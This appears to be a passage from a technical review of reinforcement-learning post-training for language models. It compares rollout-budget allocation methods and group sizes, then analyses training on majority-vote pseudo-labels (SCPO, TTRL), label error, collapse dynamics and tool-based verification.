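HORA and AdaRoll-GRPO give extra rollouts to prompts that have produced only failures, while other methods give such prompts fewer. Pilot-Commit, which Kim and colleagues propose, first samples a small pilot set of rollouts for each of three times as many prompts as it needs. It then generates the remaining rollouts only for prompts with a pilot success rate between 12.5% and 75%. It postpones harder prompts to the next pass through the data and permanently removes prompts whose pilot rollouts were all correct. The limits are lopsided because a hard prompt may become informative as the model improves, whereas a solved one usually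 stays solved. In a test with GRPO, 81% of the prompts fully solved in one pass were still fully solved in the next.

The table applies four rules to prompts with 0, 4 and 8 correct answers in 8 pilot rollouts, with an average of 32 rollouts per prompt. The VIP results use the RLOO formula with assumed predicted success rates of 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Rule | 0 of 8 correct | 4 of 8 correct | 8 of 8 correct |
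| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even split | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| VIP | 26 | 43 | 26 |
| HORA | 65 | 19 | 12 |
| Pilot-Commit | 8, then postponed | 32 | 8, then removed |

Two other recent methods move the budget away from failures. CERO, which Zong, Wang and Jiang (2026) present in *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training*, plans one budget for all of training. It scores each prompt by the expected value of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.23 after 4 successes in 8 and 0.08 after none. A prompt gets rollouts only when their estimated value exceeds a threshold, which rises when the budget is being used too fast. L2RR, from Zhang and colleagues, samples a prompt less often each time a group of its rollouts all get the same result. It also favours prompts whose updates help on a separate target set, so a prompt with mixed results can lose rollouts if its updates don't help there.

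Extra rollouts on a failing prompt help only if the model can sometimes solve it. In HORA's run with the 7-billion-parameter model, prompts without a pilot success got an average of 104 extra rollouts, which produced 3.6 correct answers. This success rate of about 3.5% is roughly a third of the 10% expected under the uniform assumption. If the true rate were 0.1%, 104 rollouts would have a 10% chance of producing even one success. The same rollouts could instead fill 13 groups of 8 on prompts with success rates between 20% and 80%, and 11 or more of those groups would contain both correct and incorrect answers.

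So the right policy depends partly on what the trainer wants. Mixed groups on moderately hard prompts mostly make the model more reliable on problems it can already solve, while a rare success on a hard prompt can help it solve one it previously couldn't. Wang and colleagues compared several rules on the same 3-billion-parameter model. For each rule, they counted how many of the 30 AIME 2025 problems the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

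| Rule for the rollouts after the pilot | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| HORA | 21 |
| Even split (GRPO, without a pilot) | 19 |
| VIP's rule | 18 |
| Everything to prompts with no pilot success | 17 |
| DARS, which adds rollouts to hard prompts up to a cap of 32 | 15 |

VIP's rule matched HORA up to 128 attempts but fell behind at higher counts, where the result depends on the rarest successes. DARS doesn't always use its whole budget, which may explain part of its deficit. Giving the whole budget to the failing prompts also lowered average accuracy on all four benchmarks, including a drop from 36.3% to 32.7% on AMC23. Even a trainer who cares most about hard problems should therefore give the other prompts some of the budget.

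The size of the budget matters too. When Wang and colleagues cut the average group from 32 to 16 and kept the pilot at 8, HORA and GRPO did about equally well on AIME 2025. Pilot-Commit has a similar weakness. It reached its target accuracy with 1.5 to 1.9 times fewer rollouts than GRPO at group sizes of 64 or 128, but at a group size of 16 the factor was between 1.0 and 1.4. (In most settings the target was the highest accuracy that GRPO ever reached. A noisy curve can hit its maximum long after it has flattened out, so these factors may be too generous.)

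Postponing makes most sense when the trainer will return to the same prompts later, since the model may solve them more often by then. If there will be only one pass, or the model has stopped improving on easier prompts, it makes more sense to use the extra rollouts now on prompts the model solves a few percent of the time. Kim and colleagues' tests support mild postponement. Accuracy was slightly lower both with no minimum solve rate and when they raised the minimum from 12.5% to 37.5%.

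### IsoCompute: how large the groups should be

These tests compare each method with an even split at the same average group size, so plain GRPO with a better group size might achieve some of the same gains. In a March 2026 study, Cheng and colleagues look for the combination of prompts per step ($B_p$), group size ($n$) and updates ($M$) that gives the best model for each total number of rollouts, $C = B_p \times n \times M$.

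The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and checks used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, for a total of 120,000 processor-hours. Cheng and colleagues built two sets of mathematics problems according to how often the main model solved them in 16 attempts. The easy set has 6,000 problems with success rates between 30% and 60%, and the hard set has 5,000 that the model solved at most once. They varied $B_p$ from 32 to 1,024 and $n$ from 8 to 2,048, up to a hardware limit on the batch, and measured average accuracy on 300 held-out problems from each set.

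Such a comparison is fair only if the model trains properly in every setting. Larger batches allow bigger steps, so Cheng and colleagues scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. On the easy set, they also added terms that keep the model's answers varied and close to the original model. They omitted these terms on the hard set, where including them made training unstable.

**The best group size rises with the budget and then levels off.** Small groups improve the model quickly before progress stalls, while larger groups improve it more slowly at first but for longer. With 32 prompts per step on the easy set, the best size rose to 512 responses per prompt, and sizes up to 2,048 brought no further gain. On the hard set, the best size levelled off earlier, and groups of 512 gave a worse final model than smaller groups did.

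The number of prompts per step mattered less than the group size. On the easy set, the final score varied by up to 9.2% when the group size changed, but by only 1.9% when the number of prompts changed. On the hard set, the ranges were 3.1% and 2.2%, small enough that noise in the scores makes the best setting harder to identify.

If the hardware fixes the batch size, the preferred split depends on how long training runs. On the easy set, more prompts per step worked better for a short run and larger groups for a long one. The hard set showed no steady trend, and more prompts could work better at intermediate lengths.

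### Why larger groups help

The mixed-group formula can't explain the result on the easy set at the start of training, because at least 94% of groups of 8 are already mixed at success rates between 30% and 60%. It may explain more later in training. Once the model solves a problem 98% of the time, only 15% of groups of 8 are mixed, compared with 92% of groups of 128, which training can still use to correct the remaining errors.

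This fits what Cheng and colleagues found when they changed the measure of success. On easy problems, the share solved in all four attempts benefited from larger groups than the share solved at least once did, so larger groups mainly made the model more reliable. On hard problems the order was reversed, and larger groups mainly helped the model find a first correct answer.

On hard problems, smaller groups nevertheless give better average accuracy. Very large groups use much of the budget on problems that stay unsolved, which leaves room for fewer updates on problems the model has begun to solve. On a set of problems with no success in 128 attempts, larger groups raised the share solved at least once in four tries, but the share solved in all four was highest at a group size of 64.

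Theory for a single problem points the other way. After $t$ updates with groups of $n$, the remaining error is at most of the order

$$\frac{A}{n\,t} + \frac{B}{t}$$

For a fixed number of rollouts, $n \times t$ is constant, so the first term doesn't change and the second is smallest with many updates and small groups.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another. Interference can't appear with only one problem. After training with groups of 8, some problems from the easy set had success rates near zero, although the model had originally solved them at least 30% of the time. At the same total budget, groups of 128 spread the improvement more evenly across problems.

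In one test, the trainer generated 256 responses per prompt to compute the advantages but used only a random 64 of them for the update. This did no better than groups of 64, and full groups of 256 did better than both, which shows that the extra responses help only if they enter the update. The benefit of larger groups therefore doesn't seem to come from a more precise group average. Cheng and colleagues conclude that it comes from broader exploration, but the test doesn't quite isolate exploration as the cause, because an update from 256 responses is also less noisy than one from 64.

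### Limits of the rule

How far the best group size rises depends on the data and the model. When Cheng and colleagues cut the easy set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best size stopped rising at 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting, where the model keeps improving on the training problems but gets worse on new ones. Both of the other models gained from groups larger than 8 at high budgets, but on easy problems their held-out scores levelled off or fell at a group size of 128.

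The direction of the effect is more robust than the numbers. The same trend appeared with mixtures of easy and hard problems, with two other training algorithms, and when the researchers counted tokens instead of rollouts. Larger groups also led to higher scores on AIME 2024, which wasn't part of the training distribution. But the limit on batch size ruled out runs that combined many prompts with very large groups, so the best group sizes they found at high $B_p$ may be small partly because of the hardware.

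For a new run, Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the group size from a fitted curve, using the fewest prompts per step that keep training stable, and spending the rest of the budget on updates. The curve must come from smaller runs with the same model and problems. Without those runs, a trainer knows only that a larger budget justifies larger groups, up to a point that depends on the model, the problems and whether average accuracy or coverage matters more.

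## Training experiments with self-generated labels

The stopping rules for votes described earlier find a model's most frequent answer with few samples, but only a training run can show how learning from that answer affects the model.

### Eight votes and a threshold

*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2025; first posted in November 2024) builds DPO pairs from votes among the model's own answers. The model answers each problem 8 times. A response with the most common answer becomes the winner, and one with the least common answer becomes the loser. In the first round, a problem enters the training set only if the most common answer has at least half the votes. Training makes the model more consistent, so in the second round the threshold rises to 70% on GSM8K and 60% on MATH. For logic puzzles, where two full solutions rarely match, the model answers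 16 times and the first-round threshold is two matching votes.

The method weights each pair by the winner's votes minus the loser's, divided by the total number of votes. With 8 votes in total, a pair with 7 votes against 1 gets a weight of 0.75, and one with 4 against 1 gets 0.375. After one round on GSM8K, the weighted version reached 61.0% accuracy and an unweighted version reached 58.5%.

The table gives the accuracy of single answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after two rounds.

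| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Reward model | 50.1% | 18.1% |
| Votes | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Gold labels | 64.3% | 20.3% |

The model trained on labels chosen by voting scored within a point of the one trained on gold labels. The comparison isn't quite even, because the voting run also included thousands of new model-written problems that the gold-label run didn't have.

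Prasad and colleagues also trained the same model on MATH pairs chosen with four different thresholds, a kind of comparison that the reports on large labelling pipelines don't include. They used gold answers to measure how much more often the winner was right than the loser. Multiplying this margin by the number of pairs gives the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of reversed ones.

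| Share of votes required | Pairs | Margin | Surplus of correct pairs | Accuracy after one round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6,700 | 18% | about 1,210 | 15.4% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44% | about 1,060 | 16.3% |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57% | about 1,030 | 17.4% |
| 70% | 700 | 68% | about 480 | 14.8% |

Raising the threshold from 10% to 50% removed thousands of pairs that were reversed or had two wrong answers, and barely reduced the surplus. At 70% the surplus halved, and the model barely improved on its starting accuracy of 14.5%. The one-point differences in accuracy between neighboring thresholds are close to what chance could produce on 5,000 test problems, so the best threshold could easily be 30% or 60%.

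### TTRL: voting inside the training loop

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, uses the vote to set the reward in GRPO. For each question, the model generates 64 responses, and the most common answer becomes the label. The update uses a sample of 32 of these responses and gives a reward of 1 to each one that matches the label. Each time a question comes up again, a new vote sets its label, so the labels change as the model learns. "Test-time" means that the model trains on the benchmark questions themselves, without their answers.

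Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On MATH-500, its learning curve came close to that of a run trained on the same questions with gold answers. But on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Gains were also smaller on harder problems. When Zuo and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest.

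After training, single answers from the 7-billion-parameter model were more accurate than a 64-answer vote by the original model. The trained model was therefore more accurate than its first set of labels, which is hard to explain if each label only teaches the answer to its own question.

Zuo and colleagues offer a partial explanation, which they call the "lucky hit". When a label is wrong, a response with a different wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of zero. This happened often early in training on AIME 2024 because the model's wrong answers varied widely, so 92% of the rewards were correct even though only 37% of the labels were.

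The 92% makes the rewards look better than they are, though. Suppose that, among 32 responses, 5 give the most common answer, which is wrong, 3 give the right answer, and 24 give other wrong answers. Those 24 correctly get a reward of 0, so 75% of the rewards are right. But the update reinforces the most common wrong answer, because GRPO gives those 5 responses an advantage of +2.32 and all the others, including the 3 correct ones, −0.43.

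### A wrong majority or an unlucky sample

A vote can give the wrong label in two ways. The answer that the model gives most often may be wrong, or it may be right and lose the vote by chance. In November 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two for questions with two possible answers. Let $p$ be the probability that one response is correct, and let $m$, the number of votes, be odd. Let $b$ be 1 if the model's more frequent answer is wrong ($p < \tfrac12$) and 0 if it is right. Let $V$ be the probability that the vote picks the less frequent answer. The probability of a wrong label is then

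$$U = b + (1-2b)\,V, \qquad \text{with } V \le \exp\!\big(-2m\,(p-\tfrac12)^2\big)$$

When the more frequent answer is right, $U = V$, and the error approaches zero as votes are added. When it is wrong, $U = 1 - V$, and the error approaches one, as with the judge that favored long answers. The bound on $V$ is again Hoeffding's inequality.

| Votes | Wrong labels if the model is right 60% of the time | Wrong labels if it is right 40% of the time |
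| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

These are exact probabilities. With 101 votes, the bound guarantees only that $V$ is below 14%.

As the number of votes per question grows, the share of wrong labels in a dataset approaches the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is wrong. If the model is right 60% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, 39% of labels are wrong with 5 votes and 21% with 101, and more votes cannot bring this below 20%.

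Votes alone can't show whether the majority is wrong, so the training method of Wang and colleagues targets only the sampling error. It makes gentler updates on questions where the vote is split. The method matched or beat the best of three earlier methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on 83 problems from AMC competitions with 16, 32 and 64 samples per question. With more samples, the accuracy of the labels fluctuated less and the model improved more steadily. The 64-sample run used four times as many responses per question as the 16-sample run, so the test doesn't show whether the extra responses would have helped more on other questions.

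### Agreement rises while accuracy falls

In another of their runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Almost all the labels were wrong throughout. Even so, the share of responses that agreed with the majority vote rose steadily to nearly 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. A trainer who saw only the agreement would have thought the run was going well.

Only 0.8% of this model's attempts were correct before training, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The failure was worse on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, where TTRL lowered the same model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%.

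### Why wrong labels can cancel

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that judging the effect of wrong labels one question at a time is misleading. A training step adds up the updates from a whole batch of prompts and applies the sum to parameters that all prompts share. With 64 to 128 prompts per update, a prompt's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, but wrong labels matter if many of them push the model in the same direction.

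Errors that share no direction grow more slowly than the useful signal. With four times as many prompts, the part of the correct update that prompts have in common becomes four times as large, while the sum of unrelated errors only doubles. Let $n$ be the number of prompts and $\varepsilon$ the share of them with a wrong majority. Let $s_g$ be the typical size of one prompt's correct update and $s_e$ that of the error a wrong majority adds. The average alignment between the correct updates of two prompts is $\rho_g$, and between two errors it is $\rho_e$. The misdirected part of the batch update, relative to the update that gold labels would give, is then

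$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon n-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(n-1)\,\rho_g}$$

If $\rho_e$ is zero, $R$ shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, whatever the error rate. Otherwise, it levels off at $\varepsilon\,(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$. For example, when $\varepsilon = 0.3$, $\rho_g = 0.02$ and $s_e = s_g$, unrelated errors ($\rho_e = 0$) give an $R$ of 0.22 for 256 prompts and 0.08 for 2,560. If the errors are as closely aligned as the correct updates ($\rho_e = \rho_g$), $R$ is 0.35 for 256 prompts and 0.31 for 2,560, and it never falls below 0.30.

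A single judge that favors long answers makes coherent errors, because it pushes the model towards length on every prompt. Coherence differs from the correlation between judges discussed earlier, which describes whether several judges get the same response pairs wrong.

### Measurements on five models

To test the argument, Wilson and colleagues computed the update that each source of labels would produce from the same responses. They compared updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Even two updates from gold labels differ if they come from different prompts, so the researchers split the prompts into halves and used the cosine between the two halves' gold-label updates as the benchmark. The last column estimates the cosine between the updates from votes and gold labels with unlimited prompts.

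| Model | Gold with gold | Votes with gold | Estimate for unlimited prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

Votes agreed with gold labels about as well as gold labels agreed with each other. The estimates of this agreement can exceed 1 because of sampling error, and all the confidence intervals include 1. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority vote was wrong on 76 prompts in the first batch. By a first-order estimate, the update from votes still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these prompts, because of what the model learned from the other prompts.

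The table leaves out prompts on which every response was right or every response was wrong, since gold labels produce no update there. When the responses are all wrong but differ, votes still produce an update, which can only reinforce a wrong answer. Including the omitted prompts for Qwen3-4B-Base left the estimated direction almost unchanged at 0.985, but raised the misdirected part of that batch's update from 0.43 to 0.75 of the gold update. A trainer with many unsolvable prompts would need larger batches to average out the misdirected part.

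### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

In the clearest test, Wilson and colleagues kept the error rate the same and changed only the pattern of the errors. They flipped some of the gold rewards for responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, choosing them at random in one version. In the other version, they flipped the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, so the errors favored short answers on every prompt. The table shows the estimated cosine between each version's update and the gold update.

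| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The update still pointed in the right direction when 30% of the rewards were flipped at random, but it pointed slightly away from that direction when the same share was flipped according to response length.

Random errors still weaken the training signal. If each reward flips with probability $\varepsilon$, a correct response gets an average reward of $1-\varepsilon$ and an incorrect one gets $\varepsilon$. The difference between them is $1-2\varepsilon$ instead of 1, so the expected update shrinks by the same factor. At a 30% flip rate, the update is 40% of its full size, and the flips add noise that takes more prompts to average out.

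The length rule is also an extreme case. An off-the-shelf reward model, which favors some responses over others on every prompt, reached 0.98, and a reward based on the model's confidence in its response reached 0.90. These are measurable losses, but an update with either reward would still mostly teach the right thing.

### Gold labels still ended ahead

Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of prompts, once with its own majority votes as labels and once with gold labels. Each step used 256 prompts with 16 responses each. At the start, the majority answer was correct on only about a third of the prompts, but the model still learned well from its votes. The table shows accuracy gains after 20 steps on MATH-500, which wasn't in the training data.

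| Measure | Gain with votes | Gain with gold labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single answers | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
| Majority of 64 answers | 2.6 points | 9.9 points |

Using votes as labels produced 90% of the improvement in single answers but only about a quarter of the improvement in the majority answer. The model mostly learned to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting.

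The model also learned something new. Of the 66 hardest-level problems with a wrong majority before training, 13 had a correct one afterwards, while only 3 of the other 68 changed from a correct majority to a wrong one. The model hadn't trained on any of these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other prompts. This also helps explain how TTRL could outperform its first labels.

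It isn't obvious why the gold run should end ahead if each update points in the right direction. One possible reason is that the errors in different steps were slightly related. Their average cosine over nine steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward, so they added up slightly faster than pure noise would. A larger batch may not solve the problem. With 512 prompts per step, the voting run was still behind after 10 steps, although the difference was within the margin of error.

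Old labels were less useful than fresh ones of nearly the same accuracy. After 20 steps, labels from the original model were right on 33% of prompts and labels from the current model on 35%. But the old labels produced 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the current ones. A trainer who relies on votes should therefore collect new ones as the model changes, which favors votes that take little compute over a large one-time labelling effort.

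### More votes or more prompts

Training averages out label errors across the batch if they differ from prompt to prompt, so there is less need to remove them with extra votes. A calculation on the earlier dataset shows how much this can matter. Four fifths of its questions have a 60% success rate and one fifth have a 40% rate. The trainer has a budget of 10,100 responses and makes one preference pair from each question on which the answers differ.

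| Votes per question | Questions | Right pairs | Wrong pairs | Surplus divided by the square root of all pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2,020 | 1,101 | 741 | 8.4 |
| 101 | 100 | 79 | 21 | 5.8 |

The last column compares the useful signal with random scatter. With 5 votes, 40% of the pairs are wrong, but across the batch the signal is stronger relative to the scatter than with 101 votes.

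The answer changes if the errors on the hard questions all stem from the same misconception. With 5 votes, the easy questions contribute a surplus of about 481 right pairs and the hard ones a surplus of about 120 wrong pairs. With 101 votes, the figures are about 77 and 19. The ratio is four to one in both cases, so adding votes or questions doesn't weaken the misconception relative to the correct signal. To weaken it, the trainer needs labels from a source that doesn't share the misconception.

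The calculation assumes that every pair is equally useful for training, that new questions cost nothing, and that extra votes only improve the label. In GRPO, the responses that supply those votes can also be used in the update, and Cheng and colleagues found that larger groups help when they are. TTRL generates 64 responses and trains on 32, which is therefore hard to justify on statistical grounds, though it saves computation in the update. None of these studies compared more votes with more prompts at a fixed sampling budget.

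### When more problems make collapse more likely

Training on many prompts can also be risky. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, October 2026) starts from a finding by He and colleagues earlier that year that training on a model's own votes was stable with up to 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward kept rising while the model got worse. In extreme cases of such collapse, a model gives the same answer to every problem.

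Ding's explanation is a race. Some parameters affect mainly one problem, while others shift all answers in the same way, for example towards a favorite number. Suppose that, by chance, the model leans slightly towards one answer on all problems. That answer then wins more votes, training rewards it, and the lean grows. It stops growing once the model has settled on firm answers to most problems. With $N$ problems, each one gets only $1/N$ of the training signal and settles more slowly, while the shared parameters collect the signal from all of them. Collapse occurs above roughly

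$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,G}$$

problems, where $\delta$ is the size of the initial lean, $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared parameters, and $G$ is larger for models that are less sure of their answers.

In one set of simulations, the threshold was about 536 problems. Above it, the reward approached 100% while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the level of chance. Raising the batch size from 8 to 128 problems helped very little, moving the threshold only from 355 to 765. In a small Transformer trained on a digit-comparison task, removing the shared direction completely prevented collapse, and putting it back made the collapse return. Ding didn't test pretrained language models, and the formula often underestimated collapse even in the small Transformer.

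A common remedy is to reward variety. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates that, for groups of $G$ responses, a bonus for rare answers prevents collapse onto one answer if its coefficient exceeds about $1/\log(G-1)$, or 0.37 for 16 responses. This threshold applies if the trainer adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the trainer adds it afterwards, the coefficient has to be two to three times as large.

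The bonus keeps correct answers among the samples but can't overturn a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration that treats all answers alike never changes their order. In their test on MATH-500, it raised the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts but lowered the accuracy of single answers. This trade is reasonable only if a checker will later choose among the answers.

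### Do the accounts conflict?

The three studies mostly describe different stages of training on self-generated labels. Wang and colleagues' formula gives the error of one label, Wilson and colleagues' measurements concern the direction of one update, and Ding's model follows the effect of many successive updates. Even if the majority answer is wrong on most prompts, as in the Qwen3-4B run, the model can still learn something useful from the batch.

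The runs also differed in length. Over 26 steps, the Qwen3-4B run used fewer than a quarter of its 29,000 problems, so it did not need to repeat any. The failed run on AIME 2025 made 240 passes through the same 30 questions, with 24 in each batch. In estimates from three models, the shared signal outweighs the prompt-specific part only with more than about 37 to 66 prompts. Repeating a question also repeats its error, so the error no longer cancels out. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail on repeated prompts and widely held misconceptions, but they tested neither case directly.

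Repetition alone doesn't cause collapse, however. Wang and colleagues ran TTRL on AIME 2025 with five models, all with the same number of passes.

| Accuracy before training | Accuracy after TTRL |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3% | Collapsed |
| 0.8% | Collapsed |
| 2.4% | 3.3% |
| 6.1% | 17.4% |
| 8.0% | 15.2% |

The two models that almost never solved a problem collapsed, and the other three improved. With 30 questions, 3.3% is a single problem, but the pattern fits the idea that a model needs some correct answers to build on.

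Low accuracy doesn't fully explain the failures either. Across the six benchmarks, TTRL improved 23 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, made 4 worse and collapsed in 3. All ten combinations on AMC and MATH-500 improved. On GPQA-Diamond and the MMLU-Pro questions, five of ten got worse or collapsed, though the models started with accuracies of 24% to 54%. Both of these benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a preference for one letter would push the model in the same direction on every question. That would fit Ding's mechanism, but it's a guess, because the questions also differ in subject from those in the other benchmarks, and the MMLU-Pro set is the largest of the six.

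The evidence is mixed on whether a large set of prompts is safe. In Ding's model, the shared lean grows at the same rate however many problems there are, but a large set is dangerous because the answers take longer to settle, which gives the lean more time to grow. A short run on many fresh prompts could therefore end before the lean becomes a problem. The Qwen3-4B run is consistent with this, but its answers became much more random after step 15, and Wilson and colleagues didn't analyze that phase. Until someone tracks a long run on fresh prompts, a trainer who uses votes should regularly check accuracy on a small set with gold labels and stop training when it falls.

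### Checking votes with tools

Since neither votes nor prompts can correct a shared error, some methods change how they use the votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when the consensus is strong, and adds negative labels to rule out other answers. Negative labels are probably safer than positive ones when wrong answers are scattered, because an answer with very few votes is usually wrong even if the majority is wrong too. But requiring a strong consensus doesn't help when most of the model's samples give the same wrong answer.

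*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same failure, in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and gains votes in each round. It uses a tool to check the answers, so that outside evidence can change the label.

Such a check can make the majority vote correct even when most of the model's responses are wrong. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time on a two-answer question, and a program written to check each response accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. If only accepted responses vote, the correct answer gets $0.32/(0.32+0.18) = 64\%$ of the votes. Drawing more votes then makes the label more reliable, whereas without the check it would make the label less reliable.

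The benefit depends on the check failing for different reasons than the model does. If the model misreads the question and writes a program based on the same misreading, the program will confirm the wrong answer. If this raised the acceptance rate for wrong responses from 30% to 60%, the correct answer would get only 47% of the votes, and extra votes would again make the label worse.
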